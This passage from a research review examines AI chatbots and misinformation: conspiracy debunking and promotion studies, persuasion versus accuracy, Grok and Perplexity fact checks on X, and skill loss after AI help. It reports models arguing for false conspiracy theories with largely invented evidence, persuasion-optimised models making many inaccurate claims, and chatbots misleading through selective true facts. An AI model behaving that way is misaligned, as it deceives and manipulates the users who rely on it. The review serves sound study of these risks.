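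Debunking most clearly outperformed promotion in its effect on what people said they would post. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of participants who said they would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who said they would post against it rose by 22. Promotion by Claude, Gemini or Grok raised the share who said they would post in support by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

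Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing a claim that may be false than about privately believing it. Their data support this, because the advantage for debunking was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved toward the chatbot's side. The effect therefore looks more like a change in people's threshold for posting than in their ability to judge the theory. The study included too few true theories to show whether a debunking chatbot would make people just as reluctant to post about a real conspiracy. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish false theories.

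### Theories nobody discussed

Arguing about one conspiracy theory also changes belief in others. In the first of the 2024 studies, participants rated 15 well-known false theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories a participant had not discussed fell by 3.1 points after debunking and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that participants had initially believed, it fell by 9.4 points after debunking and by 3.3 in the control group.

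In the first of the 2026 studies, people who heard a case against one conspiracy theory became less inclined to believe others, and people who heard a case for one became more inclined to believe them. The analysis was exploratory, but it helps in interpreting the earlier spillover result. The most likely explanation is a change in response bias, with people becoming more or less ready to accept conspiracy theories in general. Learning to weigh evidence better could explain why the effect of debunking spread, but not why a chatbot's made-up evidence for a theory such as chemtrails made people more inclined to believe others.

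That change could be reasonable, since someone who becomes convinced that a government covered up one crime has some grounds for thinking it covered up another. But the change would affect belief in true theories as well as false ones.

The 2024 participants also rated three true conspiracies, about MK Ultra, the tobacco industry and Operation Northwoods (a rejected American military plan to stage attacks and blame Cuba). Costello and colleagues used only the 15 false theories for their main estimate of spillover. Belief in the true ones would help show whether the spillover was skepticism or better discernment. Three items make a coarse measure, though, because each person's hit rate can take only four values.

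### Events that are still unfolding

A chatbot arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested theories about events so recent that little such evidence existed. They recruited 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 with such views about the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Each experiment took place within eleven days of the event.

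Some participants talked to a debunking chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. The debunking chatbot lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points compared with the unrelated conversation and about 6 compared with the list, so the known facts alone did little.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman or his motives. The chatbot relied less on facts and logic than chatbots had when debunking older theories. It more often advised caution, asked open questions and recommended credible sources. This advice is sensible but gives no information about which theory is right, and it would weaken a correct early suspicion as well as a false one.

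Some evidence suggests that participants became more skeptical of conspiracy theories in particular, rather than of everything. After the assassination attempt on Trump, the debunking conversation did not detectably change trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. After Kirk's death, when officials had provided more information, the debunking conversation raised that trust by about 5 points compared with the unrelated conversation.

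Two months after the first attempt to assassinate Trump, a second gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. Participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot in July were less likely than the others to think that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. Their odds of thinking so were about half as high, so if half of the others thought so, about a third of the debunking group would have. The July conversations couldn't have taught them facts about the second incident, so the lasting effect was either a more careful way of thinking or a general lean against conspiracy theories.

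In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment a few weeks after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Debunking had no detectable effect on conspiratorial beliefs about the shooting (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). It did lower agreement with general conspiracy claims, such as the claim that hidden groups control world events, by 3.3 points, but this effect was only narrowly significant (p = .044).

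### Chatbots that have to be truthful

If people follow a chatbot about equally whether it is right or wrong, changing the chatbot may protect them better than relying on their judgement. In the third of the 2026 studies, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. Debunking conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Promoting them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The share of false claims in conversations promoting the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

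Promotion became weaker because the chatbot sometimes didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and because its arguments were weaker when it did. It failed to comply in 14.8% of the conversations, often ending up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Since belief rose by 4.6 points on average overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. On this estimate, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the loss, and non-compliance accounts for the remainder. Costello and colleagues put more weight on non-compliance.

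The weaker arguments suggest that people do respond to the quality of evidence. The researchers compared promotion with debunking using only conversations where GPT-4o would argue for the theory if told to. When both sides had to stick to the truth, promotion moved people 3.1 points less than debunking. The analysis was exploratory and the result narrowly significant (p = .045), but it makes sense because there is usually less true evidence for a false theory than against it. A chatbot that can invent evidence makes up the shortfall. People may therefore be fairly good at weighing the evidence they are given, even though they are poor at noticing when some of it is fake.

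A chatbot can also mislead with true statements by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which psychologists call paltering. Among the conversations in which the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, belief still rose in the quarter with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second. A user who checked such a chatbot's statements one at a time would find few errors and might end up more confident in a false conclusion.

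In the fourth study, the researchers allowed four advanced models to invent evidence and left their ordinary safeguards in place. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%, even though it had no instruction to be truthful. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among participants in these conversations, although the instructions were meant to raise it. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the theory in 88–97% of conversations, and 41–89% of their supporting claims were false.

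These gains came from the chatbot rather than users' own judgement, since GPT-5.2 led people toward the truth much as Grok led others away from it.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Companies and campaigns may want chatbots to be persuasive without wanting them to lie. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined how making chatbots more persuasive affects their accuracy. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The experiments measured agreement with political opinions, so they can't measure truth discernment, but the researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

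The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive, and was also more effective than storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

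Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 in a typical condition. The chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in a typical condition. Optimising an assistant for persuasion could make users adopt more of its conclusions while making those conclusions less reliable.

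Inaccurate claims don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told the model Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

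This seems to conflict with the conspiracy studies, where GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to be truthful. The subject matter probably explains the difference. On most political issues, a chatbot can find plenty of true facts to support either side, so making up false ones adds little to its persuasiveness. There are far fewer true facts to support the claim that the moon landing was faked. Requiring chatbots to be truthful should therefore protect people better against plainly false claims than against one-sided arguments about policy.

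## Asking Grok and Perplexity on X whether a post is true

On the social network X, users choose which claims to check and which chatbot to ask, whereas researchers made both choices in most of these experiments. Users can reply to a doubtful post, tag Grok (X's own AI assistant) or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity, and ask whether the post is true. The bot answers publicly under the question, and Grok usually does so within about a minute.

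Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with them. Most concerned politics, economics and current events. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share, 17.8%, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages. Of the users, 76.8% had tagged Grok only once in that sample, though the real share of one-time users is probably lower because a random sample misses much of what any one person asked. Still, people who consult a bot only occasionally get little chance to learn when it is wrong.

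### How often the bots agree with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The researchers also queried Grok-4 through its API, and Rand reports that it agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. According to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), the September 2026 version of Renault and colleagues' paper uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of these posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%.

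These figures are far below the 80–91% accuracy of the GPT-5.1 chatbots in He and colleagues' experiments. But the posts people ask about on X are evidently harder to judge than the headlines used in those experiments, since professionals who looked at the same post disagreed about 40% of the time.

Agreement rates also don't show whether a bot errs by approving false posts or by rejecting true ones. X users can attach corrections to posts through a system called Community Notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites a finding from the first version of Renault and colleagues' paper that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts flagged as misleading in Community Notes. This range is a rough estimate of f, the share of false claims that an assistant calls true, and is probably too high, because users can write a note about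 a post's framing without disputing its main claim. Wack and Warren found that 37% of the notes displayed on posts Grok had judged true were of this kind. Community Notes can't provide a matching estimate of h, the share of true claims that an assistant calls true, because X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate.

### What the survey experiment measured

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, who saw fact checks from the bots, sometimes with the bot's name. The fact checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks do in other studies.

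The abstract reports a single result for "belief accuracy", with no separate figure for accurate posts, so we can't tell from it whether people came to believe true posts more, false posts less, or both. Rand describes the same result as a shift "in direction of fact-check", which differs from a shift toward the truth whenever a bot is wrong. If readers moved 10 points toward every verdict and 80% of verdicts were right, they would move only 6 points toward the truth on average.

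This experiment is therefore good evidence that people follow the bots' verdicts, but weaker evidence on whether they become more discerning. Like the other experiments with fact checks on the screen, it measured people's judgement while they had help. It also assigned fact checks to people who hadn't asked for them, so its results may not apply to users who do ask.

### Half of the questioned posts were true, according to Grok

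Wack and Warren looked at which posts those users ask about. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". After they excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, 29,294 remained. Grok rated 19,042 of them either true or false, and 51.4% of those true. Of all the posts it answered about, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest.

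Grok's verdict was "true" 51.4% of the time, but the share of posts that were really true could be quite different. If Grok calls 80% of true posts and 10% of false posts true, the 51.4% would mean that 59% of the posts were true. If it calls 90% of true posts and 25% of false posts true, only about 41% were. As a check, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, which makes a wildly wrong figure unlikely, although two AI models can make the same mistakes.

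Wack and Warren conclude that when people doubt a post enough to ask about it, the post is about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate. But not everyone who asks is in doubt. Some users tag Grok to mock the poster, and others may half believe the post and want support for it. When Wack and Warren kept only the requests that an AI model had classed as sincere, the share of true posts rose slightly, to 53.2%.

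Users could be quite good at noticing suspicious posts and still question about as many true posts as false ones if true posts are much more common, so an even split doesn't mean that they pick posts at random. For example, if nine in ten posts on X were true (an invented figure), the questioned posts would divide almost evenly only if users were about 8.5 times as likely to question a false post as a true one.

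Community Notes and professional fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations that a claim is true. Contributors to Community Notes judged the post not misleading in 27.3% of the notes they wrote on the questioned posts. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X's rules prevent it from displaying any of them. Among 39 professional fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true". One exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers and gave a verdict of "true" 74% of the time. This suggests that fact-checkers publish so few confirmations mainly because they look for falsehoods.

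### Why the share of true claims matters

The next table shows how accurate people with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 would be if their criterion stayed fixed while the mix of claims changed. In the first mix, 20% of claims are true, roughly as in a professional fact-checker's output. In the second, 60% are true, which is possible for the posts people question on X.

| Criterion c | True claims believed | False claims believed | Correct if 20% of claims are true | Correct if 60% are true |
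|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 82% | 46% | 60% | 71% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 77% | 64% |
| 1.4 | 18% | 3% | 81% | 50% |

The moderately skeptical person in the third row is right 77% of the time with the first mix and 64% with the second, despite judging each claim the same way. A study that measured only accuracy could therefore make the same assistant look helpful or harmful, depending on how many true claims it included.

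The best criterion also depends on the mix. At a plausibility of x, a claim is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from the true curve as from the false one. Multiplying by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of true claims, gives the odds that the claim is true, and a person who wants as many correct answers as possible should accept the claim if those odds are better than even. The best cut-off is therefore

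c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With a d′ of 1, the response criterion that maximizes accuracy is about 1.4 when 20% of claims are true and −0.4 when 60% are. Someone who learned what to expect from published fact checks might reasonably settle near 1.4. If they applied that criterion to the posts people question on X, and 60% of those were true, they would be right only half the time.

A system that only corrects falsehoods could make its users more doubtful in general, because they repeatedly learn that a claim they had thought plausible was false and never learn that a claim they had doubted was true. Wack and Warren cite experiments in which common measures against misinformation also lowered belief in factual information, as well as evidence that confirming accurate content strengthens belief in it. The human fact checks in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment also strengthened belief in true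 headlines, and this accounted for most of their benefit.

The absence of a correction on X is almost no evidence that a post is true, though people may take it as a sign of truth. X displayed a note on 1.6% of the questioned posts that Grok had judged true and 7.0% of those it had judged false. If we take Grok's verdicts as correct, 51.4% of all questioned posts were true, compared with 52.8% of those without a displayed note and about 19% of those with one.

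Grok confirms some posts and disputes others, but Bobek and colleagues found that its replies usually reach only small audiences. Its answers are also hard to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30% named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Grok may also be replacing Community Notes to some extent. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after X introduced Grok. However, the earlier trend was based on only three months of data. Bobek and colleagues also found that a Grok exchange about a post did not predict later correction activity. If people are switching to Grok, they are moving from a system that displays only corrections to one that confirms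 posts about as often as it refutes them.

### Who asks which bot

X users also choose their bot partly along party lines. Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. On posts that both bots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. They gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", 13.6% of the time, so the answer to those posts depended on which bot a user asked.

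Although Republicans favour Grok, both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds have done in earlier research. Users from both parties were also more likely to question posts by Republicans.

The bot's name also affects how people respond to its fact checks. In the survey experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those from Perplexity. This is probably because trust in Grok is highly polarised.

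*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) offers experimental evidence for this explanation. ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting participants' misconceptions when the researchers had led them to see it as biased against their party. This happened whether or not the misconception suited the participant's party. Without such prompting, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

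A verdict can also be more credible when it goes against its source's apparent interests. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), warnings from either side's fact-checkers reduced participants' belief in false news that suited their politics. When false news went against their politics, warnings from their own side had no significant effect. Warnings from the opposing side did reduce belief, perhaps because a fact-checker seemed more objective when it faulted news that favoured its own side. Belief in real news did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that the warnings caused general doubt, but with only about 70 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

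In the first study by He and colleagues, politically distant chatbots were less convincing when they confirmed distant headlines, and the regression shows by how much. Each extra point of distance from the chatbot, on a seven-point political scale, changed the shift in trust in true headlines by

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

Politically distant chatbots raised trust more than like-minded ones for headlines close to the participant's own politics, but less for headlines more than about two points away. For a headline four points away, a chatbot that was also four points away raised trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared the participant's politics. That is a large loss, since a correct "True" verdict raised trust by only 0.93 points on average, and it affects the true news that people are most prone to reject. The apparent advantage of distant chatbots for close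 headlines is less certain, because He and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared those groups directly.

When He and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot in the second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Across the two studies, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80–86% of true headlines, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one, so people who chose the right-leaning chatbot would have had more of their correct beliefs challenged.

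Before using a chatbot, liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how much they trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. Afterwards, conservatives trusted these headlines less than liberals did, even when the chatbot had correctly called them true. This gap did not appear in the first study, where everyone used both chatbots. Being able to choose a chatbot may have caused it, but the two studies had different participants and the researchers did not randomly assign who got to choose.

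### Opposite shifts behind an average gain

An assistant can improve people's judgement on average and still make it worse for some kinds of claim. Suppose a user has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 for all political posts before using a bot. Asking the bot raises the user's d′ to 1.4, but the user accepts welcome verdicts more readily than unwelcome ones, so c falls to −0.5 for congenial posts and rises to 0.5 for uncongenial ones.

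| Posts | Believed before | Believed after |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 69% | 88% |
| True, uncongenial | 69% | 58% |
| False, congenial | 31% | 42% |
| False, uncongenial | 31% | 12% |
| All true posts | 69% | 73% |
| All false posts | 31% | 27% |

In the last two rows, the user believes more true posts and fewer false ones overall, and a d′ calculated from all posts together rises from 1 to about 1.2. These totals don't show that the user now believes more of the falsehoods that favor their side and fewer of the truths that count against it. Myside bias has risen from zero to a full standard deviation.

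Comparing Democrats with Republicans would not reveal these shifts, because both groups could show the pattern in the table and still have the same averages. The polarised response to Grok means that the parties differ in how much they follow the bot. This would lead to myside bias in judging posts only if the bot's verdicts favoured one side or people followed them selectively.

He and colleagues' analysis could reveal such shifts, because it included each headline's political distance from the participant. In the second study, they report that trust in false headlines fell less when the headline matched the participant's politics, which would increase myside bias. But the coefficient they cite for political distance is positive (0.157), which should mean that trust fell less for headlines further from the participant's politics. That is also plausible, because people trust such false headlines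 less to begin with, so they have less trust to lose. Either the description or the coding of the variable is wrong, so it is unclear whether myside bias rose or fell.

### Personalised replies in small networks

On X, a bot's answer appears among replies from other people. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) imitated this setting with 1,265 participants around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and explained their rating. They then saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants, while in the treatment group one came from a bot built on GPT-4o mini, which tailored its reply to the participant's predicted news sources and style of argument. Each session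 had three rounds, with two false statements and one true one.

The researchers measured how far each rating moved toward the correct end of the scale. The average movement was 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper swaps the two groups, but the text and figures agree that the bot helped.)

This "shift toward accuracy" counts a drop in belief as an improvement for false statements and as a loss for true ones. Because two of the three statements were false, a bot that only made people more skeptical would still produce a positive score. If it lowered belief in every statement by 0.75 points, the average shift toward accuracy would be (0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75)/3, or 0.25 points, which equals the whole difference between the two groups. Proma and colleagues report that the effect held for both true and false statements, so general skepticism is an unlikely explanation.

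The measure can't show whether participants judged better or just deferred to the bot, because the researchers told the bot whether each statement was true and it always argued for the right answer. The experiment also had no bot that gave the same facts without personalising them. The gain may therefore have come from replacing an uninformed stranger with a well-informed source, and personalisation may have added nothing.

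In each round, participants also chose three of six accounts to follow. In the treatment group, 70% followed the bot at least once. Proma and colleagues also conclude that the bot led people to follow humans who were more accurate. On a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (least accurate), the accounts they followed averaged 1.55 with the bot and 2.02 without it. The researchers left out the most accurate account each participant followed, so that the bot itself would not improve this figure.

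That correction seems to favour the treatment group. Participants who followed the bot lost only the bot and kept both people they had chosen, while control participants lost the most accurate of their three. If human ratings were spread evenly over the scale and everyone chose at random, the remaining accounts would average 2.0 for those who followed the bot and 2.6 for the control group. This 0.6 gap is larger than the 0.47 that Proma and colleagues observed. It would arise only in rounds where participants followed the bot, so it could explain much of the result but perhaps not all of it.

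## What remains when the chatbot is taken away

Nearly all of these experiments tested people while they had the chatbot's help, or tested them later on claims they had already looked into. BallotBot users answered the same questions again after a week, and people who had argued with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory still doubted that theory two months later. Neither result shows that people became better at judging new claims. Two experiments tested this directly, one with people who used a chatbot repeatedly over a month and the other with people in three countries who had a single session with one.

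### A month of real and fake news pictures

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 British and American adults through three sessions, two weeks apart. Each item they judged was a picture with a headline, either real news or an AI-generated fake. In every session, participants judged two real and two fake items, discussed each one with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged it again. They then judged four new items without the chatbot.

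The chatbot could examine the picture and search Google for the headline. It tried to change participants' minds if they were wrong and backed them up if they were right.

Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average (22.4 in week 0, 15.3 in week 2 and 26.1 in week 4). But accuracy on the new items fell from session to session.

| Judgement | Change in accuracy from week 0 to week 4 |
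|---|---|
| Unaided, before the dialogues | −6.8 points (not significant) |
| Aided, after discussing the item | about −3 points (calculated from the other figures) |
| Unaided, new items straight after the dialogues | −15.3 points (p < .001) |

The 15-point fall is the difference between two tests that each came straight after a set of dialogues, one in week 0 and the other in week 4. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes it as a comparison with people's performance before the study started. The top row of the table is the closest to a comparison with people's original ability, because in week 4 participants made those judgements two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. A lasting loss of skill should show up there too.

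The data can't rule out a real fall in unaided performance before the dialogues. The two unaided falls differ by 8.5 points. If both were measured about equally precisely, that difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could explain why participants did worse after the dialogues than before them.

### Less sensitive and more credulous

The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from fake items. Every two weeks, accuracy dropped by 12.9 points on fake items and 1.5 on real ones. Over the month, the share of fake items that participants judged real (F) rose by about 26 points, while the share of real items they judged real (H) fell by about 3.

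Converting these changes into d′ and c requires a starting accuracy. The next table shows the results for three possible values, assuming that participants were equally accurate on real and fake items in week 0.

| Accuracy in week 0 | H, week 0 to week 4 | F, week 0 to week 4 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 57% | 40% to 66% | 0.5 to −0.2 | 0 to −0.3 |
| 70% | 70% to 67% | 30% to 56% | 1.0 to 0.3 | 0 to −0.3 |
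| 80% | 80% to 77% | 20% to 46% | 1.7 to 0.8 | 0 to −0.3 |

In each case, d′ falls by roughly 0.8 and c by 0.3. Participants became worse at telling real items from fake ones and also more credulous. The loss of sensitivity alone would have made them reject more real news, but the lower threshold made them accept more of everything, and for real news the two effects nearly cancelled out. (In the first row, participants end up believing more fake items than real ones. That is unlikely, so either they started above 60% or the true loss is smaller than the estimate.)

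A single cause could produce both changes. Suppose someone calls an item fake whenever they spot a flaw in it, such as a deformed hand, and otherwise calls it real 70% of the time. If they spot a flaw in 57% of fake items and in no real ones, H is 70% and F is 30%. If they later spot flaws in only 20% of fake items, F rises to 56% and H stays at 70%. These figures nearly match the table's middle row, although the person is still just as willing to believe an item when they spot no flaw in it.

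### Why participants missed more fakes

Participants might have spotted fewer flaws because they had lost some skill, because they were trying less hard, or because the fakes in week 4 were better. Rani and colleagues favour the first explanation, that relying on the chatbot weakened participants' own abilities, but acknowledge that they had no group doing the same task without AI.

It is hard to rule out that the fakes were more convincing in week 4. The researchers spread 49 items over the three sessions, or about 16 per session if they divided them evenly. Their regression adjusts for differences between participants but not between items, so a few unusually convincing fakes in that week would look like a decline in ability. Differences between the fakes would also fit the smaller falls in accuracy before and during the dialogues.

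Tired or bored participants might have clicked through the final test, which came at the end of a 40-minute session. But careless clicking would have to be very common to explain the whole decline. If accuracy started at 80%, about half of the week 4 judgements would have to be careless, with about three-quarters of those careless answers being "real". If it started at 70%, over two-thirds of the judgements would have to be careless. The researchers had already excluded people who failed attention checks, so fatigue probably explains only part of the decline.

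Experiments on other tasks support the idea that people make less effort after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. If the same happens with news, people should do worst straight after a dialogue and recover somewhat before the next session. The estimates suggest this pattern but are too imprecise to confirm it.

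However, an earlier experiment by the same team found no loss after a single session. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested 80 people on headlines with pictures, including a real photograph of Donald Trump at a McDonald's that many thought was fake. Accuracy was about 60% before participants talked with the chatbot, 90% afterward, and 60% again on new items without it. Any loss must therefore either build up with repeated use or have been too small for this experiment to detect.

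Rani and colleagues also point to a study of doctors who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the doctors found growths in 28.4% of procedures done without AI before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. But the study wasn't randomised, it covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Other measures, such as the number of growths found per procedure, did not fall significantly. The study is weak evidence that using AI erodes medical skill, and even weaker evidence that it erodes the ability to judge news.

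### Misplaced trust

Participants could also have stopped looking for flaws because they had come to trust the chatbot to find them. In their written comments, 18 of the 67 moved from skepticism about the chatbot to confidence that it was teaching them something. Rani and colleagues describe these people as feeling more skilled while getting worse. But the decline they cite is averaged over all participants, so it doesn't show whether those 18 got worse.

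The classification of the comments is also shaky. Rani and colleagues classed 8 people as growing skeptics and 14 as becoming dependent, but they quote the same remarks from one participant as an example of each group. This participant said in week 4 that the chatbot had checked the sources and that they themselves had been "fairly passive". That could be a complaint about the chatbot or a description of dependence.

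The conversations offer some further evidence. Participants' agreement with the chatbot, measured by keywords, rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. But the keywords included "yes", "ok", "sure" and "alright", which people also type when they want to finish a task.

Before the study, the researchers removed the 6 of 55 items that the chatbot had misclassified, so it had the right answer for every item participants discussed. Participants therefore had good reason to follow it and little chance to learn when to doubt it. A chatbot that sometimes made mistakes might have kept them more alert, but it would also have misled some of them, so we can't tell which way removing those items affected the result.

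Of the 105 people who joined the study, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10. The analysis compares the same 67 people over time, so these losses can't have created the decline by changing who was in the sample. But they do make the result less representative, since people who finish three long sessions may differ from those who don't.

The paper reports 1,512 judgements in each phase, but 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions would make only 804. It would take 126 people to make 1,512. The study's code, which Rani, Danry and colleagues published as *Dialogues with AI and Misinformation Discernment*, compares two conditions, but the paper doesn't include this comparison, so the total may include a second group. The regression behind the 15.3-point fall seems to use about 660 judgements, which is plausible for 67 people once items they had seen before are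 excluded, so the mismatch probably doesn't affect that result.

### Why the dialogues taught so little

Whatever caused the decline, a month of discussing news with an accurate chatbot brought no measurable improvement in unaided judgement. One likely reason is that the chatbot's main advantage was its access to Google. In a small test before the study, it judged every item correctly when it could search and see the picture. Without search, it judged 43% of the items correctly, partly because it declined to answer some. When it did answer, it was correct about 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

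Participants learned something from watching the chatbot. One wrote in week 4 that a story found on only one site is probably false. That rule is useful, but it can't help someone who has only a headline and a picture. A test that let people search for themselves might have shown that they could apply some of what they learned without the chatbot.

Some dialogues also contained no lesson about spotting fakes. One participant correctly judged an item about the World Economic Forum to be fake, with 60% confidence. The chatbot then described the Forum's founder, purpose and achievements but never mentioned the item's picture. The participant's confidence rose to 75%, although nothing in the conversation had given them a reason to be more confident.

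People can learn more when they see the reasoning. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a system in which two teams of AI agents debate a claim using Wikipedia evidence and a panel of AI judges picks the winner. Some participants read transcripts of these debates. All participants then judged without help whether ten new claims, five true and five false, were accurate.

| Group | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ | c |
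|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61% | 27% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Read AI debates | 70% | 18% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

This looks like transfer, because sensitivity was higher among those who had read the debates, while response bias was the same. But the test came straight afterwards and used only ten claims, so the readers may just have been in a more critical mood, and the gain might not last. The result still counts against the idea that AI explanations can never improve unaided judgement. Han and colleagues also found that when the system's verdict was wrong, its explanations could strengthen readers' misconceptions.

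### A questioning chatbot in three countries

Jaidka and colleagues tested a single session, but with the control group that Rani and colleagues lacked. They randomly assigned about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore to discuss news items with a chatbot, read a written fact check, receive links to sources, or read unrelated news. (Their own figure of about 2,200 people seems to count only the chatbot and control groups.)

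The false items paired a genuine photograph with a misleading caption. One photograph showed a 2020 pro-Trump parade in an Amish community in Ohio. The caption said that more than 200,000 Amish people in Pennsylvania had registered to vote for him in 2024.

The chatbot asked participants to compare the picture with the caption, then the caption with the evidence, and to consider the source, before it summed up and said whether the claim was true, false or misleading. The researchers hoped people would learn this procedure and use it on other claims. About half the participants returned a week later and judged more items, some of them new, without help.

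Immediately after the session, the chatbot group scored 3.27 on the researchers' five-point discernment scale and the control group scored 3.21, a very small difference (0.097 standard deviations, p = .023). The written fact check and the links did not produce significant gains, but the chatbot group led the fact-check group by only 0.03 points, too little to show that the chatbot worked better. All three treatments reduced people's willingness to share false items by about the same amount.

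### What the discernment score measured

Participants rated each item from 1 to 5 for how truthful it seemed (T) and again for how fake it seemed (K). The score for a false item was

½[(6 − T) + K]

and for a true item it was

½[T + (6 − K)]

A person's discernment score was the average over all the items they rated. Jaidka and colleagues argue correctly that people can't raise this score just by calling everything accurate, but people can raise it by calling everything fake if most of the items are false.

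The paper never states how many items were true. Its description of the materials says all participants saw "six pieces of multimodal fake news", and an appendix repeats that all six were misinformation, but the scoring rules refer to true items. Judging by the Indian data, there were probably no true items, or one at most, unless the survey was set up to show everyone a false one. Each participant there saw only two or three of the six items, and almost everyone who had a discernment score also had a score for sharing false items. If three of the six had been true and the survey had drawn items at random, a fifth of those who saw two items would have seen no false one and so would have had no such score.

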